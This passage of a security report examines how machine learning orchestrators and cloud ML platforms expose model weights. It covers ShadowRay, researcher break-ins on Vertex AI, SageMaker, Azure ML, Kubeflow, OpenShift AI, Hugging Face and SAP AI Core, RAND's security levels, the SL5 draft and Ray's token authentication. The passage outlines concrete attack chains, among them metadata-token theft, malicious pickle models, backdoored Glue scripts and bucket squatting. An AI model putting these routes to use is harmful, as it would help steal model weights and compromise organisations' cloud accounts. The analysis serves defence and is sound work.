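Lava valued the hardware at $100 million, or about $8,300 per GPU. That is a fraction of the price of an H100, so the total must include many cheaper cards. Lava found H100s and newer data-centre models, but also consumer models such as the RTX 4090. The average organization had about 40 exposed GPUs, and all 12,000 would fit in one large training cluster.

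An exposed monitor is evidence of poor network control, but it does not let a stranger run code. The readings show which GPUs a server has and how busy they are, which could help an attacker choose a target. Lava also found a flaw that lets outsiders crash the monitor and perhaps slow the server's other work. The official record, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), rates the flaw's effect on integrity (an attacker's ability to alter data) as "none". Adding Lava's 2,000 servers to a count of open Ray clusters would therefore combine servers that leak information with clusters that strangers can control.

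The scans suggest how such exposure arises. Lava found 71 of the open monitors at the GPU cloud provider Voltage Park, which confirmed that its customers had installed all of them. A customer may assume that the provider's network is closed, while the provider assumes that the customer has set up a firewall. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* quotes Lava co-founder Yakir Kadkoda as saying that customers often don't know what they are "inheriting or exposing." An operator who leaves the monitoring port open may well have left an orchestrator's port open too, but the reported figures do not show how often.

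### Clusters that scanners miss

Scanners can also undercount clusters, because some networks block scans and some operators move Ray to an unusual port. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys detects 97% of the services on the 100 most popular ports but only 62% of those on all ports. A dashboard may also share an IP address with other websites and appear only to visitors who request it by domain name.

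A firewall hides a cluster from internet scans but does not stop a job submitted from inside the network by a malicious package or a developer's browser. The scans therefore can't measure how many private clusters would give such a job access to model weights.

Scans also usually can't identify a cluster's owner. An address may belong to a cloud provider, pass from one customer to another or serve several machines, as BTW Media points out about another of Lava's counts. Even broad categories of owner depend on how hosts are classified. In SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, consumer and other fixed-line networks account for 56% of exposed Ollama hosts under one classification. Under another, home and telecom networks account for 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies.

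Internet scans also don't measure the value of the models on the clusters they count. A student's test installation counts the same as a cluster with a company's best model, and a busy GPU may be training a valuable model or mining cryptocurrency. Oligo wrote that many of the servers it counted belonged to startups and research labs, but it did not name them. None of these counts identifies a cluster at a leading AI laboratory, perhaps because the laboratories keep their orchestrators off the internet. The counts don't show how well the laboratories separate jobs from weights on their private networks.

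## Researchers' test break-ins on machine learning platforms

Security researchers measure how much a running job can reach by opening an ordinary account on a machine learning platform, submitting a job and recording which files, credentials and machines its code can access. An internet scan cannot show this. The researchers don't have to break in to run their code, because customers pay the platform to run code for them.

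Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SAP and Hugging Face. In most of the tests, the job obtained a platform identity with far more rights than the job needed.

### From a read-only role to root on a Ray cluster

Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for building and running AI models, can set up Ray clusters for its customers. Customers group their storage, databases and machines into projects. An employee with the Vertex AI Viewer role can view a project's machine learning resources but is not supposed to change them. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) found that Google's web console nevertheless showed Viewers a link that opened a command line with root privileges on the head node of the project's Ray cluster.

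The head node also had the identity of the Custom Code Service Agent, one of the accounts that Google creates and manages so that its services can work inside a customer's project. Shparaga and Hasson, who published their findings with the security company XM Cyber, used the command line to request a token for this account from the metadata service, the local address where code on a cloud machine obtains credentials. The token let a Viewer read and change data in the project's storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The service agent's role also includes permission to create tokens for other accounts, but this token's narrower scope blocked such requests.

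An intern with read-only access could probably have copied or replaced the 800-gigabyte model's checkpoint if the company kept it in a bucket in such a project. Google told XM Cyber that the service was "working as intended", but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether the service needed a fix. The default was still in place when XM Cyber published its findings in January 2026.

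Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already used the same service agent in a 2024 test, described in *ModeLeak*. The team started with only the permission to create custom jobs on Vertex AI. Its job ran under the Custom Code Service Agent, which could read and write every storage bucket in the project and read every BigQuery table. Google fixed the problem that Unit 42 reported, but more than a year later XM Cyber could still use Ray to reach storage and BigQuery through the same service agent.

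### The confused deputy problem

XM Cyber calls its finding a confused deputy attack. A deputy is a program that acts on other people's requests but has its own permissions. The standard example is a compiler that is allowed to write to a billing file to record each person's usage. Users have no access to that file. But if a user tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, the compiler overwrites the file, because it checks its own permission to write there but not the user's.

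A managed machine learning platform can easily become a confused deputy. Its service agent needs access to customers' data, and the provider doesn't know in advance which bucket a job will read, so the simplest choice is to grant access to all of them. The platform then runs the customer's code on a machine where that code can request the service agent's credentials. An attacker who gets the token can do anything it permits, whereas the compiler in the original confused deputy example could only be misused to write files.

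A researcher can find a confused deputy by comparing the permissions someone needs to start a job with those the job has when it runs. Shparaga and Hasson did this for Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents (programs in which a language model can call software tools). They needed only permission to update an existing AI agent. After hiding malicious code in its currency conversion tool, they could use another service agent to read the project's chat sessions, the AI agents' stored memories and files in storage buckets.

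Unit 42 confirmed the storage access in *Double Agents* (2026) by deploying its own agent. It used the same service agent to read all the storage buckets in the customer's project and to download private container images with Google's own code for the service. It could not open one restricted Google bucket that it found mentioned in a file. Google told Unit 42 that the service agent could not alter the images that other customers' agents run on.

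Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account. Customers who do this can limit an agent to the buckets it needs, but they have to know about the problem first.

### Notebooks and job queues on Kubernetes

Red Hat sells OpenShift AI, a machine learning platform built on Kubernetes. It includes Kueue, a job queue that decides when jobs may start. In the vulnerable versions, every user who could log in had a role that let them create jobs, even in namespaces reserved for the system. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could place a job in one of these namespaces, choose a powerful service account for it and copy that account's token. By repeating this with more powerful accounts, the attacker could eventually get root on the control plane's machines.

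OpenShift AI mistakenly extended the privileges that come with creating pods beyond a user's own namespace. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725*, a data scientist with an ordinary notebook (a web page for writing and running code) could become administrator of the whole cluster.

Red Hat scored the flaw at 9.9 out of 10 but rated it "Important" rather than "Critical" because an attacker would need an account. That is a low barrier on a shared cluster, where everyone who submits jobs has an account. Three Red Hat employees found the flaw. The company learned of it on 19 September 2025 and made it public ten days later, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-10725* (2025). Red Hat released corrected versions and advised administrators to give permission to create jobs only to people who need it.

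A similar problem affected Kubeflow, an open-source machine learning platform for Kubernetes. In *How To Break Multi-Tenancy Again and Again*, Lehawany and Nobis (2026) started from an ordinary user's notebook. Its service account could edit the rules of Istio, the software that directs network traffic within the cluster. According to TROOPERS's *How To Break Multi-Tenancy*, slides on the same research, a rule in the attacker's namespace could apply to the gateway that all Kubeflow users connect through. The researchers diverted a small part of each visit to their own pod. The visitors' browsers then sent the pod their session cookies, which identify users who have already logged in.

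The gateway was the deputy here, because it applied a rule set by someone who had no authority over it. With another user's cookie, an attacker could probably have opened anything in Kubeflow that the user could. Kubeflow's developers removed the notebook account's permission to edit Istio's rules, but the researchers warn that many other projects have similar flaws. The researchers, writing as Lorin and Sven (2026), report in *From Black Hat USA 2026 to ERNW Whitepaper 78* that they also demonstrated attacks on Istio and on Traefik, another program that routes traffic, and that one of their attacks gave them cluster administrator rights.

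### Default roles on Amazon's cloud, including Ray's

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) examined the default roles that AWS customers receive when they set up services without choosing their own. The default role in the quick setup for SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning platform, could list, read and write files in every S3 bucket in the customer's account.

To test what this allowed, Aqua put a malicious model on Hugging Face and deployed it in SageMaker. The model included a Python file that SageMaker runs automatically. This file found the buckets where Glue, Amazon's data processing service, kept its scripts, and added a backdoor to the scripts in each bucket. The next time Glue ran one of these scripts, the backdoor would send the attacker the credentials of Glue's own role. Turning off the option to trust code from the model's author would not have prevented this, because that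 option applies only to Hugging Face's software and not to SageMaker's. An attacker could do this without an account in the victim's AWS environment, as long as an employee there was willing to try a new model.

On AWS, Ray automatically creates a role called `ray-autoscaler-v1`, which gives Ray nodes full access to S3. Aqua found this access written into Ray's source code and showed that it puts more than the stored files at risk. Several AWS services keep instructions in S3. One of them, CloudFormation, creates machines and accounts from template files. If an attacker changes a template just before an administrator uses it, CloudFormation may create a new role with administrator rights for the attacker. A job that can use Ray's role could therefore go from reading and writing files to controlling the company's AWS account.

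Aqua did not report carrying out this attack from a Ray cluster. But the SageMaker test showed that the first part of the attack, changing another service's files, was possible with a role that had nearly the same storage permissions.

AWS told Aqua that its services were operating as expected, but it narrowed the default roles for SageMaker, Glue and EMR (another data processing service) and emailed affected customers. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* notes that the new SageMaker permissions apply only to newly created resources, so customers with older resources have to narrow the roles themselves. Ray's developers had not replied to Aqua when it published its findings.

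### Replacing another user's script on Azure

Orca Security (2025) ran its own code on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning without needing permission to submit a job. The platform stored its job scripts in a storage account and read them from there at each run. Orca created a user who could only read and write files in that account, then replaced a script as that user. At the next scheduled run, the platform executed the new script with the permissions of the machine that ran the job.

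A default single sign-on setting also let code on that machine act as the person who had created the machine. In Orca's test, this person owned the Azure subscription, which contains all the resources a customer manages together. The script used the owner's permissions to make the low-privileged user an owner too.

Microsoft replied that this was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machines. Anyscale had similarly argued that anyone inside Ray's boundary is already trusted. But Orca's script also read a secret from a key vault that the researcher had created outside the machine learning service, so the damage was not limited to what was inside the boundary. Microsoft has since changed the platform so that jobs run from a saved copy of the code, and replacing the file in storage no longer affects them. It also promised to turn off single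 sign-on by default in a future version.

NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes another attack on the same platform, in which someone with the read-only Reader role could run code in other people's notebooks. Microsoft has fixed this flaw as well.

### The 2024 tests on Hugging Face and SAP AI Core

In April 2024 Wiz reported a test of Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets visitors try models on the company's servers. Wiz uploaded a private model in the pickle format, containing code that ran when the server loaded the model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files for dangerous code but ran even those it flagged, because many legitimate models used the format.

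The code ran in a Kubernetes pod on Amazon's cloud. From there, Wiz could request the underlying node's credentials and exchange them for the node's Kubernetes identity, which let it list the cluster's pods and read secrets. In a separate test of Spaces, a Hugging Face service for hosting applications, Wiz's code ran while the service was building a container image. Wiz found a store of images shared by many customers and could overwrite every image in it.

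Wiz recommended blocking pods from accessing the node's metadata service and requiring authentication for the image store. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on mitigations and later adopted Wiz's commercial monitoring product.

Wiz's *SAPwned* (2024) describes a test of AI Core, a platform from the software company SAP. The researchers signed up as customers and submitted an ordinary job. SAP's admission rules stopped the job from running as root, and a network filter blocked it from reaching SAP's internal services. But the rules let the job run under the filter's user ID, and the filter did not check traffic from that ID.

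On the internal network, Wiz found six file shares that required no password and held customers' code and training data. No confused deputy was involved, because SAP's system checked nobody's identity. Wiz also found Tiller, a program that installs software on Kubernetes. Tiller accepted instructions from anyone who could connect to it and carried them out with its own permissions, much like the compiler in the standard example. Wiz used it to install a pod with administrator rights over the cluster.

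Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February, but twelve days later Wiz bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May, and Wiz said that the research had not compromised any customer data. Wiz also broke into a third platform, Replicate, and presented the three tests together at the Black Hat conference that August, as TechTarget reported.

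### How close the tests came to model weights

Unit 42's 2024 report gives the most detailed account of researchers copying weights, in its description of the second test. The team deployed a poisoned model on Vertex AI, and the model's code ran under a service account with read-only access. That access was enough for the code to list the clusters that served the project's models, download the container images of every deployed model and copy the storage buckets with the model files.

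The buckets also held adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's console did not let customers export these language models, but this did not stop someone from copying the files from storage. Unit 42 took files only from its own test project, so the test shows that a deployed model could be used to copy other models in the same project, but does not show that it could reach other customers. An adapter is of limited use without the base model, which Unit 42 did not report copying. Google has fixed this flaw too.

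Most of the other tests reached places where weights might be, or permissions that would have allowed someone to read them.

| Test | Right at the start | Evidence about model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ray on Vertex AI, 2026 | Read-only Viewer role | Access to storage buckets; no model copied |
| Vertex AI Agent Engine, 2026 | Permission to update or deploy an agent | All of the project's buckets readable; no model copied |
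| Kubeflow, 2026 | An ordinary user's notebook | Other users' session cookies captured; no model reported |
| OpenShift AI, 2025 | Any user account | Administrator rights would include access to models; Red Hat describes the risk, not a test |
| SageMaker, 2025 | None, if an employee deploys the attacker's model | Every bucket in the account readable; the test changed scripts, not models |
| Azure Machine Learning, 2025 | Write access to the scripts' storage | Secrets read; no model reported |
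| Vertex AI model deployment, 2024 | Permission to deploy a model | All deployed models and their adapters copied within a test project |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Permission to run a job | Other customers' models within reach; Wiz retrieved the secrets of its own account |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Permission to upload a model | Accounts differ |

In its original report on Hugging Face, Wiz wrote that it "could gain" access to other customers' models. According to a later summary in Wiz's database of cloud incidents, the researchers did gain this access. Holmes, in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism*, reported that the researchers were able to view and edit customers' private models. None of these accounts describes Wiz opening a particular customer's model. Researchers have good legal and ethical reasons to stop before that point, so a responsible test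 on a platform with real customers may only be able to show that access was possible.

In 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw in Google's Vertex AI that let an attacker with no rights in a victim's project obtain the victim's model weights. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, Google's software generated a predictable bucket name. An attacker who knew the customer's project ID could create a bucket with that name first, and the software would then upload the model to it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google added a random element to the name on 31 March 2026 and a check of the bucket's owner on 15 April. Narrower permissions for jobs would not have prevented this attack, because the customer's own upload sent the weights to the attacker's bucket.

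### Reach and frequency

After the ShadowRay attacks, investigators could see that the attackers had opened reverse shells but not everything they had done with them. In a test, the researchers know which account they started with, which requests succeeded and which failed. The failures can be as useful to an operator as the successes. For example, XM Cyber's token could not create tokens for other accounts, and Unit 42's read-only account could not start or delete a container. Providers can also repeat the tests. Google and Microsoft did not dispute that the behaviour occurred, though they disagreed with some of the researchers about whether it was a flaw.

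The tests don't show whether attackers have used these routes, or how often. They also don't show what share of platforms is vulnerable, because researchers choose which platforms to examine and a team that fails to escape its container is less likely to publish. Most of these teams work for companies that sell cloud security, which gives them another reason to publicize their successes.

A test project may also be easier to steal from than a real company. Unit 42's models were all in one project, while a careful company might keep its best model in a separate one. The reports did not measure whether a company's security staff would have noticed the theft.

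The platforms in these tests were all commercial products or open-source software that outsiders could try. A leading AI laboratory's training cluster usually has no outside customers, so an attacker can't get in by signing up. But it still has employees with limited permissions and jobs that install packages from the internet. If the cluster's jobs run under an identity that can read every checkpoint, one of those employees or a malicious package could use that identity in the same way.

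## What security standards and AI laboratories say about schedulers

Most public evidence about leading AI laboratories' clusters consists of experts' judgments about what the laboratories need and the laboratories' own statements about what they have.

Much of the expert work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at companies that develop the most advanced models. With their help, it estimated how feasible 38 attack methods would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, one for each class. Each level adds measures to the level below.

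| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that affect an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access control for sensitive data; multifactor authentication; no more permissions than a user needs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; logs of sensitive actions; tests by outsiders |
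| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | As little code as possible with access to the weights; approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | A list of approved software; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing, which protects data while a processor uses it |
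| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for all weights not in production use |

An exposed Ray cluster that accepts jobs from strangers fails even SL1, which covers untargeted attacks like ShadowRay. Requiring a token would fix this. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but its threat model only includes them from SL3. Ray's assumption that everyone on the network is trustworthy is therefore incompatible with SL3.

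The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible.

### What the levels would require of an orchestrator

Several measures in RAND's overview tables would restrict orchestrators, although the tables do not list orchestrators separately. At SL3, any code with access to the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. This means keeping a small trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a secret to stay secret. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability." At SL4, the critical parts should be few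 enough for people to review comprehensively, often by hand.

Slurm fits this poorly. On the 1,000-node cluster described earlier, the trusted computing base includes the controller, a root process on every node and 1,004 installations of MUNGE. None of these programs needs to read model weights, but a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

The orchestrator also affects how many people can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Suppose 20 researchers have permission to open a checkpoint, 15 engineers administer the orchestrator, and 200 other employees can submit jobs under a service account that can read the checkpoint. Then 235 people can obtain the weights, even if the storage service lists only 20 people and one service account as authorized readers. RAND's interviewees raised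 a similar concern about emergency access for administrators, which can bypass several layers of security.

RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently failed to stop one attack in ten, two layers would let through one in a hundred and four layers one in ten thousand. On Kubernetes, however, the API server enforces both the access rules and the admission rules, so they count as only one layer against an attacker who controls that server.

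RAND lists Ray among its examples of real attacks and writes that flaws in it allowed attackers to "compromise models." Oligo Security's findings don't support that, because they show access to models but no stolen or altered ones. RAND also classifies the case as a deliberate compromise of the machine learning supply chain, although the attackers did not tamper with Ray before its users installed it. The case has more in common with RAND's examples of poor configuration, such as the nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases without passwords that attackers held to ransom in 2017. The distinction matters because reviewing Ray's code for tampering before installing it would not have stopped ShadowRay, whereas checking the firewall could have.

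### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre companies. It wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, published in March 2026. It addresses an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

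The draft's central proposal would greatly restrict what orchestrators can do, though it doesn't mention them by name. Systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and serving, would run in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated sections of a larger network that itself has no outside connections. Only software that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed could run in an enclave. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively, and experiments devised by AI models would run elsewhere, with limited privileges.

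Ray in its usual form would break these rules because its workers run whatever function the driver sends, without checking for a signature. An orchestrator could still work in an enclave if it only chose when and where to run approved programs.

Thiergart and colleagues also want to prevent composition attacks, which signatures alone would not stop because they combine operations that are each authorized. For example, a program that saves checkpoints and a program that sends results out of the enclave might both have valid signatures. An attacker who controlled the orchestrator could use the second program to send out the weights saved by the first. The draft suggests having an accelerator's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order.

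If everything else failed, a hardware limit on outgoing data would slow the theft. The draft does not specify how low the limit should be. A limit of one megabit per second would still let the enclave send out about 125,000 characters of plain text every second, but copying the 800-gigabyte model would take 74 days, compared with eleven minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Taking over the orchestrator would not help an attacker exceed the limit, provided the orchestrator has no control over the device that enforces it.

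Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and highly disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave.

The limit would also do little to protect a laboratory's methods, since a one-megabyte training script would take only eight seconds to send. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five further security levels for such knowledge, and lists source code and experimental systems among the places where it is found. An orchestrator is one such place, because jobs often include their source code.

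To guard against insiders, Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve critical operations on the weights. At least one must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group, whose members the laboratory would rescreen every 13 months. The researchers doubt that private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

An attacker who has taken over an orchestrator's controller can skip a two-person approval check if only the controller performs it. If the node verifies both approvers' signatures before it starts a job, the attacker also needs their keys.

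### What laboratories disclose about their own clusters

OpenAI began running Kubernetes on Amazon's cloud in 2016. Its head of infrastructure, Christopher Berner, said in CNCF's *OpenAI*, a case study by the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, that the company used it "mainly as a batch scheduling system." By January 2021, OpenAI had scaled a single cluster to 7,500 nodes, according to its *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021). It used this infrastructure for both large models such as GPT-3 and small, quick experiments.

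OpenAI valued the simplicity of this arrangement, which let researchers scale up their work without changing their code. But an attacker who took over the API server of such a cluster would control 7,500 nodes. These accounts are several years old, and OpenAI may divide its clusters differently now.

OpenAI's 2024 account, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes research systems that ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with Kubernetes as the orchestrator. Microsoft's identity service checked logins and looked for unusual ones. Kubernetes access rules limited permissions to what the work required, and admission policies added another control. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that OpenAI separated parts of the network.

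In the earlier example of a well-configured Kubernetes cluster, controls of this kind kept an attacker who had a researcher's password from reaching the weights. But access rules can confine a user to one namespace or open the whole cluster, and an admission policy can block privileged pods or only issue a warning. Maginative describes the published details as "high-level," so an outsider can't tell from them how strict the rules are.

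Cisco (2026) wrote in June that OpenAI had chosen network security technology from Isovalent, a company Cisco bought in 2024. The technology is based on Cilium, open-source software that can control which pods communicate with each other. The post promotes a Cisco product and draws on a case study by OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's network separates jobs.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published in May 2024, called for six security measures to complement existing ones, but this is not evidence that OpenAI had adopted them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, commit the companies to safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. RAND found in 2024 that such policies did not yet include concrete security plans.

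Later policies can use RAND's levels to fill that gap. *Safety & Security Framework*, an example of such a policy, requires measures that meet at least the goals of SL3. A company that adopted this wording would promise to stop criminals and insiders but could still choose how to run its orchestrator.

People from several laboratories contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind, but state that the acknowledgement does not imply endorsement. MATS, a research programme, writes that the SL5 team is building mock data centres in coordination with laboratories. This is evidence that the laboratories are interested in SL5, but not that their working clusters meet it.

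To check a laboratory's description independently, testers would have to run a test like XM Cyber's on the laboratory's own cluster, starting with an ordinary employee's permissions.

### From criminals with an open port to states

People who worry about the theft of advanced models can draw on ShadowRay for an argument about much more capable attackers:

1. Criminals who entered Ray clusters through an open port could run code on every node.
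2. A state could enter a closed cluster by using an unknown flaw or stolen credentials.
3. Once inside, the state would have the same privileges as the criminals.
4. Those privileges are enough to copy the weights.

The first premise has the best support, from the ShadowRay 2.0 attacks.

RAND's evidence for the second comes from attacks on other kinds of software. Since 2014, investigators have detected an average of 30 flaws a year that attackers were using before the software's makers knew about them. An earlier RAND study found that after an exploit developer discovered a flaw, a median of five years passed before an outsider detected it. The MUNGE flaw disclosed in 2026 shows that orchestrators can depend on software with serious undiscovered flaws, although an attacker needed access to one of the cluster's machines to exploit it.

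None of this is a documented case of a state entering a leading laboratory's orchestrator. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. That would explain the lack of known cases, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the experts' claim. The second premise may eventually apply to more than states, since Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with less funding.

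The third premise is too broad. An orchestrator doesn't check motives, so a spy and a cryptocurrency miner with the same credential have the same privileges, but they may not start with the same credential. The ShadowRay attackers could use the whole cluster immediately, whereas a state with one researcher's password for a well-configured Kubernetes cluster would need another flaw or credential to exceed that researcher's permissions. The premise does hold if the state takes over the controller.

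The fourth premise depends on where the weights are stored and whether an attacker can copy them out. Unit 42 copied models from its own test project on Vertex AI, but investigators have not shown that the ShadowRay attackers took any models. Keeping the weights on a separate cluster or strictly limiting outgoing data could make this premise false even if the other three were true.

It is plausible that leading laboratories do not run open clusters, since no published scan has identified one at such a laboratory and OpenAI describes checks on logins. This is an objection only to the first premise, and it limits how far that premise applies without making it false. The number of ShadowRay victims is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often attackers break into leading laboratories.

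The objection does not affect the second premise, which is already about a closed cluster. To rebut the third premise, a laboratory would need to show that its access rules confine an attacker with a stolen employee credential. OpenAI's account gives some reason to think its rules might do this, but not once an attacker controls the API server.

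## Limiting who can submit jobs and what a job can reach

Operators can require a token from everyone who submits a job to Ray, which would have kept out the ShadowRay attackers. However, a token does not restrict what a job can reach once it has started. To keep a running job away from model weights, operators need separate clusters, narrower cloud roles and limits on outgoing data, and they have to set up most of these outside Ray.

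### How Ray checks a token

The token is a random string that works as a single password for a whole cluster. Ray's user guide and its notes for developers, Ray's *Token Authentication*, describe these steps:

1. An operator runs a Ray command that generates the token and saves it in a file in the operator's home directory.
2. The operator copies the file to every node and to every machine from which people will submit jobs. On a cluster of several machines, the operator also sets the environment variable `RAY_AUTH_MODE` to `token` on each one.
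3. A Ray program that sends a request looks for the token in an environment variable or a file and adds it to the request's header.
4. The receiving process compares it with the token that the cluster started with, and rejects the request if the token is missing or wrong.
5. A person who opens the dashboard in a browser pastes the token in once. The browser then keeps it in a cookie for up to 30 days.

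Besides the Jobs API, the token check covers the GCS, the raylets and the agents on each node, according to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, an announcement on Anyscale's blog (Saglam, 2025). Someone without the token should therefore no longer be able to send pickled objects to Ray's other ports, or submit a job through an agent's port, as happened in the REF3364 intrusion. Ray exempts some connections within a node, such as those to the object store. Its developers also have to add the check to each new web service by hand, so a new service could be left open if they forget.

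### The slow change of default

Ray 2.52.0 came out on 26 November 2025 with the check off by default. Five days earlier, Saglam had announced that the feature would "ship as an opt-out", which normally means it is on until someone turns it off. A reader could easily have concluded that upgrading was enough to enable it.

Leaving token authentication off by default soon received its own vulnerability number, CVE-2025-34351 according to Miggo. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and scores the flaw at 9.3 out of 10. This complaint is harder to dispute than the one from 2023. Anyscale argued then that authentication did not belong in Ray, but Ray now had authentication and left it off. However, switching it on for everyone would have broken many clusters when they upgraded, because their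 nodes had no token. That justifies some delay, though the delay left operators exposed. Researchers found that a web page could delete Ray jobs (CVE-2026-27482), and OSV (2026) noted that the requests involved were unauthenticated by default.

*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) still described tokens as opt-in on 19 August 2026, two days after CISA listed the browser flaw. Ray 2.59 changed the default for local clusters in the following months. The new default for all clusters was planned for 2.61, but at the end of November 2026 PyPI, the public index of Python packages, listed 2.60.1 as the current version. The change was therefore still unreleased three years after Anyscale had promised authentication.

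| Ray version | A script starts a new local cluster | An operator runs `ray start --head` with no token and no authentication setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52 to 2.58 | No authentication unless the user enables it | The cluster starts without authentication |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | Ray creates a token and requires it | The cluster starts without authentication and logs a warning |
| 2.61, unreleased | Ray creates a token and requires it | The command fails |

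The last column matters most for attacks like ShadowRay. The change in 2.59 protects a developer experimenting on a laptop, where the main danger is a malicious web page. Operators commonly start a cluster of several machines with `ray start --head`, and a newly rented cloud machine usually has no token file, so version 2.60.1 will still accept a stranger's job if the dashboard is open to the internet.

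Ray's documentation for version 2.61 describes a safer setup, in which a node or client without the right token fails to connect and Ray never falls back to running without authentication. Operators can still turn authentication off, and clusters on older versions will stay as they are. There appears to be no public count of how many clusters require a token.

### One token for all users and nodes

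If 50 researchers submit jobs from their own machines to a 1,000-node Ray cluster, there are at least 1,050 copies of the token. The Slurm cluster described earlier has about as many copies of its MUNGE key, but Ray's token is easier to steal. A Slurm job needs root to read the MUNGE key. Ray stores its token in plaintext and normally runs jobs under the same account as the processes that use the token, so strict file permissions can stop other accounts on the machine from reading it but not the jobs themselves.

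The usual setup on Kubernetes has the same weakness. According to Ray's guide for KubeRay, the operator generates a token and puts it in an environment variable in every Ray container. Ray's general guide recommends keeping tokens in files because other code can read environment variables. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers read environment variables in their attacks.

A running job already has full access to its cluster, so the token gives it nothing more while it runs. But the token doesn't expire, so a malicious package could copy it during a data-cleaning job and use it a month later from any machine that can connect to the cluster. To revoke the token, the operator has to restart the cluster with a new one and distribute it to every node and user. The operator has to do the same when one employee leaves the company.

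*Securing non-human identities*, a Cloudflare post by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, distinguishes an identity from the credential that proves it and the policy that determines what it may do. Ray's shared token is only a credential. It doesn't identify who submitted a job, and anyone who has it is allowed to do anything.

Clusters that the operator meant to separate can also end up sharing a token. In Ray 2.61, the command `ray up`, which launches a cluster on cloud machines, uses the token stored on the engineer's computer. An engineer who launches a research cluster and a serving cluster from the same laptop gives both the same token unless they choose a different one. A research job could then read its own cluster's token and use it to submit a job to the serving cluster, if the network lets it connect. Ray also sends the token unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so anyone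 who can observe the traffic can copy it.

### Checking individual users through Kubernetes

Since version 2.55.0, Ray can delegate access checks to Kubernetes, with each person using their own token. Ray sends the token to the Kubernetes API server, which identifies its owner. Ray then checks whether the owner has the `ray:write` permission for that Ray cluster. An administrator can withdraw one person's permission without restarting anything, but the change may take up to five minutes to take effect because Ray caches valid tokens.

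This solves the problem of the departing employee and makes submissions traceable to a person. It does not limit what that person submits, and any job can still read the service account token that all the containers share. In Ray's example configuration, that account can write to Ray clusters in its namespace, apparently including clusters other than its own. An operator who copies the example should therefore put the serving and research clusters in different namespaces.

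Ray's guide also shows how to log in with a Google Cloud access token instead of one made for Kubernetes. This is convenient, but it gives Ray's head node a credential that also works elsewhere in Google Cloud. An attacker who controlled that node could collect tokens from employees who submitted jobs and use them to impersonate those employees in Google Cloud until the tokens expired, usually after about an hour. A token valid only for the Ray cluster would avoid this.

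### Separate clusters and network rules

If the company in the 800-gigabyte example serves its model from a separate Ray cluster, that cluster also needs its own token, cloud role and folder for the weights. Its firewall should accept jobs only from the machine that deploys new versions of the model, and customers' queries only on the port meant for them.

A firewall can do little to stop a job from spreading within its own cluster, but it is much better at keeping the job out of other clusters. Saglam advises operators to draw the network boundary as tightly as the work allows, because every machine inside it is "in effect, authorized to submit work." A single office network that includes the cluster, the researchers' laptops and a public website's servers would be far too wide.

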